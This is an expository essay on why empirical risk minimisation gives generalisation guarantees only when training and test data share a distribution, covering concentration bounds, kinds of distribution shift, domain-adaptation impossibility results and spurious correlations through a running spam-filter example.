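# Why Empirical Risk Minimisation Gives No Guarantee Under Distribution Shift or Adversarial Reweighting

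## What minimising average training error promises

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard way to train a classifier. A learner collects examples with known answers and picks the rule with the lowest average error on them. By a theorem of learning theory, given enough examples relative to the number of candidate rules, the chosen rule will probably do almost as well on new examples as on the training examples. The theorem assumes that both sets of examples come from the same probability distribution. In practice they often don't, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or spammers write messages that a filter will misclassify. Any difference between the two distributions is called distribution shift, and the theorem does not apply when it occurs.

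### A spam filter

Suppose a mail provider has 10,000 messages that users have marked as spam or wanted mail, and it needs a classifier to label the next one. A classifier is a function $h$ that takes an input $x$ (here, a message) and returns a label $y$ (spam or not). The provider lists 20 suspicious words and considers every filter that marks a message as spam if it contains any word from a given subset of the list. There are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ subsets, so the provider is choosing among about a million filters. This set of candidate filters is called the hypothesis class.

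A loss function assigns a number to each prediction. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, so losing an invitation counts the same as letting an advertisement through. Users don't always want to weight mistakes equally. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a fire alarm, where a missed fire costs a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner and a false alarm costs a 2,000-kroner call-out. But 0-1 loss is the right choice for measuring how often the filter errs.

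Write $P$ for the training distribution, the probability distribution over messages and labels that produced the 10,000 examples. The risk of a filter is its expected loss under a stated distribution, and its empirical risk is its average loss on the $n$ examples in hand:

$$L_P(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(h(x),y)], \qquad \hat L(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(h(x_i),y_i).$$

With 0-1 loss, $L_P(h)$ is the error rate over all the mail that $P$ could produce. We can't compute it because we don't know $P$, so ERM picks the filter that minimises $\hat L(h)$, which we can compute.

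A computer can simply try a million filters. It can't try every setting of a neural network, and the 0-1 loss gives it no help in searching, since a tiny change to one weight usually changes no prediction at all. In practice people therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth stand-in. The usual one is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label: about 0.11 if the model gave it 90%, and 4.6 if it gave it 1%. (A model that has stopped making mistakes on its training sample can still lower its cross-entropy by becoming more confident.)

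### Deriving the guarantee

Fix one filter before looking at any data. On each message it scores 0 or 1, so its training error is the average of $n$ flips of a coin whose bias is $L_P(h)$. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average is likely to stray:

$$\Pr\big(L_P(h)\ge \hat L(h)+\varepsilon\big)\le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The probability here is over the draw of the sample. Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$. For 10,000 messages and $\delta=0.05$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.012, so with 95% confidence the filter's true error rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the observed one.

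ERM, however, picks the filter that did best on these same messages, and among a million poor filters a few will do well by luck. In an extreme example from Seldin, someone tries to predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The hypothesis class contains every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to the ID numbers. If the sample is half the size of the student body, some rule will always have zero training error. That rule is no better than guessing on the students outside the sample, so its overall error rate is at least a quarter.

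The repair is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. With $M$ filters, the chance that the sample misleads about any of them is at most $M e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives the theorem. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $h$ in the class at once,

$$L_P(h)\le \hat L(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

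For a million filters, 10,000 messages and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.029, so a filter with a training error of 2% has a true error rate of at most 4.9%. Going from one filter to a million raises this term only from 1.2 to 2.9 percentage points, because it depends on $M$ only through the logarithm of $M$.

The inequality holds for every filter in the class at once, so it covers the 0-1 error of the provider's filter however it was chosen, even if the provider minimised a surrogate loss. If the provider minimises the 0-1 loss exactly, the chosen filter's risk is also close to that of the best filter in the class. This is because the best filter's training error is probably not far above its own risk, and the chosen filter's training error is no higher than the best filter's. With the numbers above, the risk of the ERM filter is within about 6 points of the lowest in the class.

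### Infinite classes and neural networks

If the filter instead takes a weighted sum of the 20 word counts, with real-valued weights, and compares it with a threshold, there are infinitely many filters and $\ln M$ is useless. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis solved this by counting the patterns of labels a class can produce rather than the filters in it. On $n$ messages, even an infinite class can produce at most $2^n$ patterns, and often far fewer. A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set it can shatter. Once $n$ exceeds the VC dimension, the number of patterns grows only polynomially with $n$, and a bound of the same general form holds.

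Linear rules on 20 word counts have a VC dimension of 21. The bound is valid but loose. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) uses a form that is deliberately conservative for small samples. In that form, the margin is 37 percentage points at 10,000 messages and falls below 5 only at around a million.

This approach fails for large neural networks. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, after replacing the true labels with random ones. A network with about 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but scored 9.78% on test images, about chance level. With the true labels, and without weight decay or data augmentation, the same network scored 100% in training and 85.75% on the test set. The class is rich enough to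 fit even random labels, so a bound that depends only on its richness has to allow for the random-label outcome. Such a bound is vacuous, which *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) defines as larger than the greatest possible loss.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks older theory is adequate for deep networks. The union bound above split the failure probability $\delta$ equally among the $M$ filters. One can instead split it unequally, giving each classifier $h$ a weight $\pi(h)$ that doesn't depend on the sample, and then $\ln(1/\pi(h))$ replaces $\ln M$. If the weights favour classifiers that compress to a short description, the bound is useful even for a huge network, provided training finds a compressible solution. This family of bounds includes the PAC-Bayesian bounds, which apply to classifiers drawn at random from a learned distribution. Wilson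 reports non-vacuous bounds from this family for models with billions of parameters. This seems compatible with the random-label experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which showed that the class alone can't explain good performance, because these bounds depend on which member of the class training found.

A much simpler guarantee also comes from holding back 10,000 messages, training on the rest, and applying Hoeffding's inequality to the single finished classifier. The margin is again 1.2 points, however large the network. This works only if the held-back messages play no part in any choice about the classifier. Seldin points out that if someone compares ten models on them and keeps the best, that model's score is biased in its favour, whatever the data are called.

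### What regularisation is ordinarily for

Regularisation is anything that keeps a model from fitting the training sample as closely as it could, such as a penalty on large weights (weight decay) or stopping training early. It is ordinarily used to narrow the gap between $\hat L$ and $L_P$. Suppose the provider's list had 5,000 words. ERM might include "Thursday" among the trigger words because two spam messages happened to contain it and no wanted ones did. This would lower the training error a little and raise the true error rate. A fixed penalty per trigger word keeps "Thursday" out unless including it removes enough training errors to outweigh the penalty. In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik presented a broader version of the idea alongside ERM, called structural risk minimisation, which chooses how rich a class to search as well as which member of it to keep.

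For neural networks, the effect of a penalty can be small. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, weight decay alone raised test accuracy from 85.75% to 86.03%, while random cropping of the training images raised it to 89.31%. They concluded that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for a small gap between training and test error. Both errors are measured on data from $P$, so a provider that tunes its penalty on held-back mail from $P$ gets a good penalty for $P$.

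### Where the proof uses the assumption

The theorem rests on two assumptions that people usually run together as "i.i.d.", independent and identically distributed. They do different work.

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the examples are independent. If 3,000 of the 10,000 messages are copies from one advertising campaign, the sample holds much less information than its size suggests, and the training error may converge to the risk more slowly than the inequality implies. Seldin notes that in bad cases it may not converge to the risk at all.

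"Identically distributed" is less important to the inequality than it looks. Versions of Hoeffding's inequality exist for examples that are independent but come from different distributions, and *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) relies on one. If the provider pools mail from five countries, the average error still concentrates. It concentrates around the average of the risks under the distributions that produced the sample. The assumption that future mail resembles past mail enters at one line of the argument only, where the expected training error of a fixed filter becomes its expected error on new messages:

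$$\mathbb{E}[\hat L(h)] = L_P(h) = \text{the risk on the messages the filter will meet}.$$

The first equality follows from where the sample came from, but the second is an assumption about the future that we cannot establish by checking the sample.

Now let the new messages come from a test distribution $Q$. The risk that matters to the provider is

$$L_Q(h)=L_P(h)+\big[L_Q(h)-L_P(h)\big].$$

The theorem still bounds $L_P(h)$, and more data from $P$ tightens that bound, but neither bounds the bracketed term. A held-out test set from $P$ has the same limitation because it only measures $L_P(h)$. Work on shifted data therefore adds a term to the bound. For instance, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) sets out to bound the error on the test distribution by the error on the training distribution plus a measure of how far apart the two distributions are.

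After a shift, training error is also no longer guaranteed to rank the filters correctly. Suppose 95% of the training mail goes to private accounts and 5% to businesses. Filter A misclassifies 1% of private mail and 21% of business mail, or 2% overall. Filter B misclassifies 3% of each. With enough data, ERM picks A. If the provider then signs up companies until half its mail is business mail, A misclassifies 11% of messages and B still misclassifies 3%.

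### Kinds of shift

The literature sorts shifts by what changes and what stays fixed.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | In the spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs | The probability of each label given the input | Parcel notices triple in December, and any given notice is as likely to be spam as before |
| Label shift | How often each label occurs | The mix of inputs within each label | Spam rises from 20% to 60% of mail, and spam and wanted mail each look as they did |
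| Concept shift | The probability of each label given the input | How often each input occurs | Users begin to report a newsletter that they used to welcome |
| Subpopulation shift | The proportions of the groups | The distribution within each group | Business mail rises from 5% to 50% of the total |
| Inputs never seen in training | The range of possible inputs | Nothing, necessarily | Finnish messages reach a filter that has only had English ones |

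The kinds of shift overlap. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates covariate shift with a vision model trained on daytime pictures and used at night. If the training set had no night pictures, that example also belongs in the last row.

Label shift and covariate shift are easier to confuse than they look in the table. If a message's wording is equally common in spam and in wanted mail, the probability that the message is spam equals the share of spam in all mail, so it rises from 20% to 60% when that share does. This label shift has changed the probability of the label given the input, which by definition stays the same under covariate shift. Label shift tends to fit cases in which the label causes the input. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives the example of a disease for which prevention lowers the infection rate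 but doesn't change the clinical signs of those who fall ill.

*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports that covariate and label shift are the most popular assumptions, partly because they are easy to compute with. It also reports the criticism that neither is enough on its own for common tasks. That criticism seems fair, because a real December probably brings both more parcel notices and a higher rate of fraud among them.

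### Shifts that someone chooses

Every shift in the table can happen without an adversary, in which case $Q$ doesn't depend on which filter the provider installed. There are also halfway cases, such as Seldin's example of network congestion predictions that stop being true once operators reroute traffic because of them. An adversary looks at the filter first and picks $Q$ to make its rare errors common. A guarantee against an adversary needs a threat model, which states what the adversary can do, and Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that natural shift may not supply one.

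Some adversaries can only reweight messages, changing how often each one appears but not its text or label. Suppose the filter errs on 2% of messages and the adversary can make any message up to ten times as frequent. Putting all the extra weight on the filter's mistakes raises the error rate to 20%. If the limit is fifty times, the error rate can reach 100%. ERM offers no protection against this because it minimises only the average loss under the original weights. The usual response is distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the largest risk over a set of distributions.

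Other adversaries alter the examples themselves. A spammer who writes "pr1ze" for "prize" sends a message that was never in the sample, though any human reader would still label it spam. This differs most from reweighting when the filter makes no mistakes on its training messages, because no reweighting of those messages can then produce any errors, but respelling the 20 words gets every piece of spam through.

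*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) uses a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence to describe an adversary who reweights existing examples, because that divergence becomes infinite as soon as a new example gets any probability. It uses a limit on the Wasserstein distance to describe an adversary who shifts the examples themselves. This distance is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.

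### No guarantee is not a prediction of failure

When $Q$ differs from $P$, the proof no longer applies, but the filter may still work. A shift can even help. If business customers leave and only private accounts remain, filter A's error rate falls from 2% to 1%. Under covariate shift, a filter that gives the right answer for every possible message will still make no errors, however the mix changes.

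Partial knowledge of the shift is sometimes enough for a weaker bound. Suppose 90% of the new mail comes from $P$, and the other 10% is in Finnish. A filter with a 2% error rate on $P$ will then err on between 1.8% of messages, if it gets all the Finnish right, and 11.8%, if it gets all of it wrong. The English sample provides no evidence about where in that range the error rate falls. Seldin warns that the accuracy of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* can change dramatically when the model is applied to Twitter. The size of the change depends on the model and on the two kinds of text, and measuring it requires testing the model on tweets.

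## Why no method can promise accuracy on an arbitrary new distribution

A provider that wants to test its filter on new mail needs labels for that mail, and it may have none. It would rather have a training method that guarantees accuracy on the new mail in advance. No method, even one much more sophisticated than ERM, can guarantee accuracy on every possible test distribution, and the proof is short.

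### Two worlds with the same training data

Take the filter that has only had English mail and now receives some Finnish.

1. Labelled English messages settle which English messages are spam. They settle nothing about Finnish ones.
2. So there are two possible worlds that agree about every English message and disagree about every Finnish one. Whatever Finnish mail is spam in the first world is wanted in the second.
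3. The learner receives the same data in both worlds, so it returns the same filter in both. (A learner that tosses coins returns each filter with the same probability in both.)
4. On any Finnish message, this filter is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its error rates on Finnish mail in the two worlds add up to 100%, so in at least one world the rate is 50% or more.

If a tenth of the new mail is Finnish, no method can promise an overall error rate below 5%, however much English mail it trains on. With ten possible labels instead of two, the same reasoning with ten worlds gives an error rate of at least 90% on the unfamiliar inputs. (A filter that may decline to answer can avoid these errors, but then it leaves the Finnish mail unsorted.)

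Collecting a lot of unlabelled Finnish mail doesn't help, because the mail looks the same in both worlds. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a version of this for classifiers that output sets of labels: more unlabelled inputs let us estimate the input distribution more precisely, but we can't tell from them which labelling is correct. Estimating the filter's accuracy is no easier than improving it. According to *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), if we assume nothing about the classifier, we can work out its test accuracy from unlabelled inputs only when our assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible labelling of the test inputs.

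The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but we can doubt that both worlds are possible. A provider doesn't need to plan for a world in which Finns want every lottery advertisement and report every letter from their bank. Guarantees under distribution shift generally assume that some worlds compatible with the data don't occur. The remaining question is how much we have to assume.

### Twelve points on a line

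Training can fail almost completely even under covariate shift, which keeps the probability of each label given the input fixed. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives a small example.

The inputs are positions on a line. The hypothesis class consists of threshold classifiers, each of which gives label 1 to everything left of its cut and label 0 to everything else. The training distribution puts equal probability on six positions, all with label 0. The test distribution puts equal probability on six other positions that alternate with these, all with label 1.

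| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training label | | 0 | | 0 | | 0 | | 0 | | 0 | | 0 |
| Test label | 1 | | 1 | | 1 | | 1 | | 1 | | 1 | |

Covariate shift holds because no position has one label in training and another in testing. The class contains a perfect threshold for each distribution separately, at 0 for training and at 12 for testing. The two distributions are also very similar when compared interval by interval. Training and test positions alternate, so their counts in any interval differ by at most one, and the interval's probabilities under the two distributions differ by at most 1/6.

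ERM picks a threshold that classifies all six training points correctly, and no such threshold can lie to the right of position 1. At most one test point, the one at position 0, lies to the left of such a threshold, so it misclassifies at least 5/6 of the test points. With a thousand positions of each kind, the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any interval would differ by at most 0.1%, and the error rate would be at least 99.9%.

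The problem can remain even if the test positions sometimes occur in training. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out that one can give each of them a very small training probability without changing the example much. An infinite training sample would then reveal their labels, but for any sample size fixed in advance, the probability can be so small that the sample probably contains none of them.

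### A bound on the test error

The trouble in the example is that no single threshold does well on both distributions. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved a bound that includes a term for this, the lowest combined error that any single classifier under consideration can achieve on the two distributions.

Write $P(h\neq h')$ for the share of inputs from $P$ on which two classifiers $h$ and $h'$ give different labels, and $Q(h\neq h')$ for the same share under $Q$. The divergence between the two distributions is

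$$d(P,Q)=2\sup_{h,h'}\big|P(h\neq h')-Q(h\neq h')\big|,$$

where $h$ and $h'$ range over the hypothesis class. (The factor 2 is a convention, and the bound takes it out again.) Two thresholds disagree exactly on the interval between their cuts, so for the twelve points $d$ is $2\times 1/6=1/3$.

Next, let $h^*$ be the classifier in the class with the lowest sum of training-distribution risk and test risk, and let $\lambda=L_P(h^*)+L_Q(h^*)$ be that sum. With the 0-1 loss, every $h$ in the class satisfies

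$$L_Q(h)\le L_P(h)+\tfrac12\, d(P,Q)+\lambda .$$

The proof compares $h$ with $h^*$ and takes three steps.

- If $h$ is wrong on a test input, then either $h^*$ is wrong on it too or the two disagree. So $L_Q(h)\le L_Q(h^*)+Q(h\neq h^*)$.
- By the definition of the divergence, $Q(h\neq h^*)\le P(h\neq h^*)+\tfrac12 d(P,Q)$.
- If $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on a training input, at least one of them is wrong on it. So $P(h\neq h^*)\le L_P(h)+L_P(h^*)$.

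Substituting each line into the one before gives the bound. The first term is the risk that ordinary learning theory controls. The other two terms together limit the bracketed difference $L_Q(h)-L_P(h)$, which an ordinary bound does not cover.

For the twelve points, $\lambda$ is 5/6, because a cut between positions 0 and 1 gets every training point right and five test points wrong, and moving it further right corrects a test point only by misclassifying a training point. The bound for a threshold with no training error is therefore $0+1/6+5/6=1$. A bound of 1 guarantees nothing, but it is exact for the cut at 0, which misclassifies all six test points.

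The divergence $d(P,Q)$ has two advantages over the more familiar total variation distance. Total variation compares the probabilities of all sets, including the set of even positions. That set has probability 0 in training and 1 in testing, so the total variation distance is as large as it can be, even though no threshold separates the even positions from the rest. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues also note that finite samples don't give accurate estimates of total variation for arbitrary distributions. Finite samples do give accurate estimates of $d(P,Q)$ if the class has a finite VC dimension, and the samples don't need labels. To estimate it, one marks each training input 0 and each test input 1 and trains a classifier from the class to tell them apart. The worse the best such classifier does, the smaller the divergence.

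The estimate needs a lot of data, though. With $m$ unlabelled inputs from each distribution and VC dimension $v$, the bound gains an extra term

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2m)+\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}.$$

For linear rules on 20 word counts, with $v=21$ and 95% confidence, this comes to 82 percentage points at 10,000 messages and 10 points at a million. Finding the best separating classifier is also computationally intractable for most classes, so people settle for a good one, which can make the estimated divergence too small.

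Unlabelled data cannot determine $\lambda$, however much of it there is. Suppose the filter's old users want a certain newsletter, its new users report it, and nothing in the message shows which kind of user it is for. Every filter then fails one group or the other, so $\lambda$ is large, but the newsletters look the same as before. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* describes $\lambda$ as widely recognised to be loose and impossible to estimate, and lists several later bounds that measure the distance between inputs differently but keep $\lambda$.

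### Covariate shift can't replace either condition

If the divergence and $\lambda$ are both small, ERM on the training data does well on the test distribution. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved that assuming covariate shift can't replace either condition, even for a learner that also uses unlabelled test inputs. Whichever condition is dropped, there are distributions on which any learner, with samples of any size, faces some labelling of the test inputs for which its test error is at least 1/2, no better than random guessing, with probability at least 1/2.

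Covariate shift with a small divergence is not enough to guarantee accuracy, and the twelve points nearly prove this. Suppose we keep the positions and the training labels, and add a second world in which the test points have label 0 instead of 1. In that world a single threshold classifies every point correctly, and ERM can find it. A learner gets the same labelled training points and the same unlabelled test points in both worlds, so its test error rates in the two worlds add up to 1, and at least one of them is 1/2 or more. We can make the divergence as small as we like by using enough positions.

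In this example of covariate shift, $\lambda$ is small and the training inputs fill the whole line. From left to right, the first 97% have label 1, the next 2% have label 0, and the last 1% have label 1. The test inputs all lie within that last stretch, between training inputs.

- In one world, the test inputs carry label 1. A cut at the far right gets all of them right and errs on 2% of the training inputs, so $\lambda$ is at most 2%.
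- In the other world, they carry label 0. A cut after the first 97% gets all of them right and errs on 1% of the training inputs, so $\lambda$ is at most 1%.

In each world, some threshold is nearly perfect on both distributions, but the learner can't tell which threshold to choose. ERM chooses the cut after 97% because it has the lower training error, and so gets every test input wrong in the first world and right in the second. Weighting the training examples to resemble the test inputs reverses the choice, and so reverses these results. The divergence is large here, as it has to be, because the last stretch holds 1% of the training inputs and all of the test inputs.

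Covariate shift doesn't assume that nearby inputs tend to have the same label, so it allows the second world, where every test input has close neighbours with the opposite label. A reader could reasonably object to that world, but the objection relies on adding this assumption.

Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, made much stronger assumptions about how the two distributions are related, and also assumed that a small class contains a perfect classifier for the test distribution. Even then, the total number of examples a learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In certain settings, however, most of those examples can be unlabelled test inputs, which are often cheap to collect, while the labelled sample stays at the usual size for the class's VC dimension. So unlabelled test data can help a great deal once other assumptions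 have ruled out enough possibilities.

The argument no longer applies when the learner has labelled test data, because these data differ between the worlds. Even a few labelled examples help. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues studied learners that minimise a weighted sum of two errors, with weight $\alpha$ on the error in a small labelled test sample and $1-\alpha$ on the error in a large training sample. The true value of this sum differs from the test risk by at most $(1-\alpha)\big(\tfrac12 d(P,Q)+\lambda\big)$. Raising $\alpha$ lowers this bound but makes the learner depend more on a small, noisy sample. In their experiments on sentiment classification, intermediate weights did better than using either sample alone or counting all examples equally.

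### When ordinary training does carry over

In one important case, training on $P$ works on $Q$ without adjustment. If a straight line really describes how $y$ depends on $x$, then a line that fits well for $x$ between 0 and 1 also fits well, with somewhat more error, for $x$ between 2 and 3.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, generalised this. Maximum likelihood estimation is ERM with the logarithmic loss, which for classifiers is cross-entropy. They assume covariate shift and a well-specified model, meaning that some setting $\beta^*$ of the model's $k$ parameters gives the true probability of every label for every input. Then, with high probability and for a large enough sample, the fitted model's test risk exceeds that of $\beta^*$ by at most a constant times

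$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(I_Q I_P^{-1}\big)\,\ln(k/\delta)}{n}.$$

The matrices $I_P$ and $I_Q$ are the Fisher information under the two distributions. Roughly, $I_P$ measures how precisely the training inputs determine each parameter, and $I_Q$ measures how much an error in each parameter increases the loss on the test inputs. Ge and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, which shows that no method can improve the worst case over the possible true parameters by more than a constant factor. The test inputs need not resemble the training inputs, and the density ratio may be unbounded.

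For linear regression, we can calculate how many more training examples a shift requires. Suppose there are 20 input variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1 in training, and the test inputs have the same spread but a mean that lies a distance of 10 away. Although the two sets of inputs have almost no overlap, the trace rises only from 20 to $10^2+20=120$, so the same bound requires about six times as many examples.

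This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems. In the twelve-point example the labels alternate along the line, so no threshold fits them and the class isn't well specified. Being well specified is demanding because the condition must hold even for inputs that no one has labelled yet. Suppose the truth is $y=x^2$ and we fit a line on inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1. The least-squares line is $x-1/6$, which is never off by more than 1/6 in that range. At $x=2.5$ it predicts 2.33, but the true value is 6.25. More training data from the same range would only make us more confident in this line. Ge and colleagues also prove that, with a misspecified model, maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong answer for the test distribution.

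Ge and colleagues argue that the condition is becoming more realistic, since modern models are large enough to come close to almost any true relationship. I think that size creates another problem, because their theorem also requires the training data to single out one setting of the parameters. If the word "invoice" never occurs in the training mail, nothing determines its weight, $I_P$ has no inverse, and the bound is infinite. A network with more parameters than training examples typically has many settings that fit the sample perfectly and disagree elsewhere, which is the two-worlds problem again. Even where the theorem applies, it can require a very large sample. For logistic regression, the required size is of order $k^4$ even with no shift, or 160,000 examples for 20 inputs before constants and logarithms, although Ge and colleagues say that this figure may not be tight.

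*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* contains a small experiment that fits the theory. Both the true labels and the classifier followed a logistic regression on ten inputs, and moving the test inputs away from the training inputs changed the test error only slightly.

### The reply that real shifts are not worst cases

In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) built a method on the observation that the true labelling influences which classifier we learn, but nobody chose the labelling in response, to make that classifier fail on new inputs.

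However, the impossibility argument doesn't require the new distribution to be chosen adversarially. If a fair coin decides between the two Finnish worlds, every filter has an expected error rate of 50% on Finnish mail. The only reply is that one world is much more probable than the other. If one has a probability of 95%, a filter that is perfect in that world has an expected error rate of only 5%. This reasoning is often sensible, but the probability has to come from experience with similar shifts, since the training data can't supply it.

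Rosenfeld and Garg estimate how much a shift could raise a trained classifier's error. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on training inputs and disagree with it as often as possible on unlabelled test inputs. The estimate is the critic's disagreement rate on the test inputs minus its rate on the training inputs. Adding this to the training-distribution error, plus a margin for sampling, gives an upper bound on the test error. The bound holds if the true labelling is the same for both distributions and its disagreement with the classifier increases from training to test inputs by no more than the critic's does.

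A critic that could represent any function would disagree with the classifier on all Finnish mail, and the bound would be useless. In practice the critic is a linear function of the network's internal features or outputs. This restriction makes the bound useful, but it also means the bound can be wrong, as the twelve-point example shows when the critics are thresholds. For the classifier that labels everything 0, the best critic gains only one test point, so the bound (leaving out the sampling margin) is 1/6, while the true error rate is 100%.

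In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) refined the method by no longer rewarding the critic for disagreement where training and test inputs overlap. They compared both versions, mainly on image benchmarks, with older methods that predict accuracy from the model's confidence. The table shows the versions that use the network's outputs, together with the confidence-based method that had the smallest average gap under ordinary training. A prediction is safe if the true accuracy is at least as high as predicted.

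| Method | Average gap, ordinary training | Safe predictions, ordinary training | Average gap, domain-adversarial training | Safe predictions, domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded confidence | 6.6 points | 29% | 8.3 points | 20% |
| Rosenfeld and Garg | 15.3 points | 99% | 8.8 points | 75% |
| Mishra and Liu | 11.9 points | 93% | 7.4 points | 73% |

The two critic-based methods aimed for 99%. They came close on models with ordinary training, which is evidence that these benchmarks are far from the worst case. They did much worse after domain-adversarial training, which pushes a network to produce features that look the same for training and test inputs. Mishra and Liu suggest that such features can lose information that the test inputs needed. In terms of the earlier bound, the training has made the divergence small, but $\lambda$ may have grown undetectably.

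None of this helps against a spammer, who does look at the filter first.

### Bounds for test inputs outside the training range

Some later bounds replace $\lambda$ with a direct measure of concept shift, the average difference between the labels that the two distributions assign to the same input. Chen and Xia (2025) point out in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* that this average may have no definite value. If the test distribution produces an input that the training distribution never does, the training distribution does not define a label for it. This is true of every test position in the twelve-point example.

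Their solution is to compare labels at neighbouring inputs. They pair training inputs with test inputs so as to keep the average distance within pairs small, using a form of the Wasserstein distance with an added term that makes the pairing unique. Let $S_X$ be the resulting distance between the inputs, and $S_Y$ the average distance between the label distributions within pairs. Then

$$L_Q(h)\le L_P(h)+K_hK_1S_X+K_2S_Y.$$

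Here $K_h$ limits how fast the classifier's output can change with its input, and $K_1$ and $K_2$ limit how fast the loss can change with the output and with the label. In the twelve-point example, each test position has a training neighbour at distance 1, and the labels differ in every pair, so $S_Y$ is 1. The classifier that labels everything 0 has $K_h = 0$, and absolute loss has $K_2 = 1$. The bound then equals 1, which is the true error rate.

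The bound gets this right because it uses the test labels. Estimating $S_Y$ requires labelled examples from both distributions, so the bound does not contradict the impossibility theorems. But someone with plenty of labelled test messages can measure a filter's error directly. The bound is more useful for diagnosis, because it separates the effect of new inputs from the effect of changed labels.

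*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, the 2026 version of this work, applied the bound to a contest to predict the temperature at which mutated enzymes change state. The model was trained on 60 enzyme families and tested on 120 others. The estimated bound rose and fell with the test error across families, and the analysis attributed much of that error to concept shift, which would explain why thousands of contestants found the task so hard. On PACS, a set of object pictures in several artistic styles, the bound was much looser but still tracked the error.

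A classifier that jumps from one label to another has no finite $K_h$, so the bound applies only to scores that change gradually. $K_h$ is also hard to calculate for large networks. In the image experiments, the bound covers only the last layer and treats the network's internal features as the inputs. Distances are hard to estimate in high dimensions too. The error of the standard estimate can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/k}$ in $k$ dimensions, and at that rate halving it in 20 dimensions would take about a million times as much data. Chen and Xia correct for this error by subtracting the estimated distance between two samples from the same distribution. Their convergence proof for the corrected $S_X$ leaves out the added term in the pairing, but their proof for $S_Y$ requires it, so the two proofs can't both apply to the same run.

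*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) bounds the effect of a shift on conformal prediction without using test labels. Conformal prediction gives a set of labels for each input, and aims for the set to contain the true label with a stated probability, such as 90%. It scores the labels and uses held-out data to choose a cutoff, but a shift can make the actual probability fall short. Without test labels, we don't know the true label's score, but we can score every candidate label, and the true label is one of them. The candidates' scores therefore give lower and upper limits on the distribution of true-label scores, which in turn limit the shortfall. Without prior knowledge of the shift, the limit on the shortfall may be quite loose.

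## How trained classifiers have failed on new data, and when they have not

The bounds allow a wide range of outcomes, so we have to measure how much a real shift hurts a classifier. Researchers train classifiers on one distribution and test them on labelled data from another. The results range from complete failure to drops in accuracy regular enough to predict from test accuracy on the original distribution.

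### Features that stop predicting the label

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in some other setting where people use the classifier. ERM uses such a feature, like any other, because doing so lowers the average training loss.

Suppose the mail provider's filter can use two features of each message. The first is whether the text contains a request for money, which matches the label (yes for spam, no for wanted mail) 80% of the time. The second is whether the message came through a certain bulk-mailing service, which matches the label 95% of the time because spammers happen to favour that service. Assume that half the mail is spam and that, within both spam and wanted mail, the two features are wrong independently of each other. They disagree on 23% of messages, and in those cases the service is right about 83% of the time.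 The filter with the lowest error therefore uses only the service. Its error rate is 5%, against 20% for a filter that uses only the text.

Then the service removes its spammers and signs up banks. The feature used by the filter that ERM selected now matches the label for only 5% of messages, so that filter has an error rate of 95%. The text filter's error rate is still 20%.

More training mail wouldn't have helped, because the service filter is the best one on the training distribution. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) proves more generally that a classifier that minimises the true training-distribution risk, with no sampling error, can be nearly perfect on that distribution and fail on another. The result of Ge and colleagues on well-specified models doesn't apply here. A logistic model of text and service describes the training mail exactly, but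 their theorem assumes that the probability of spam given text and service stays fixed, and the shift changes it.

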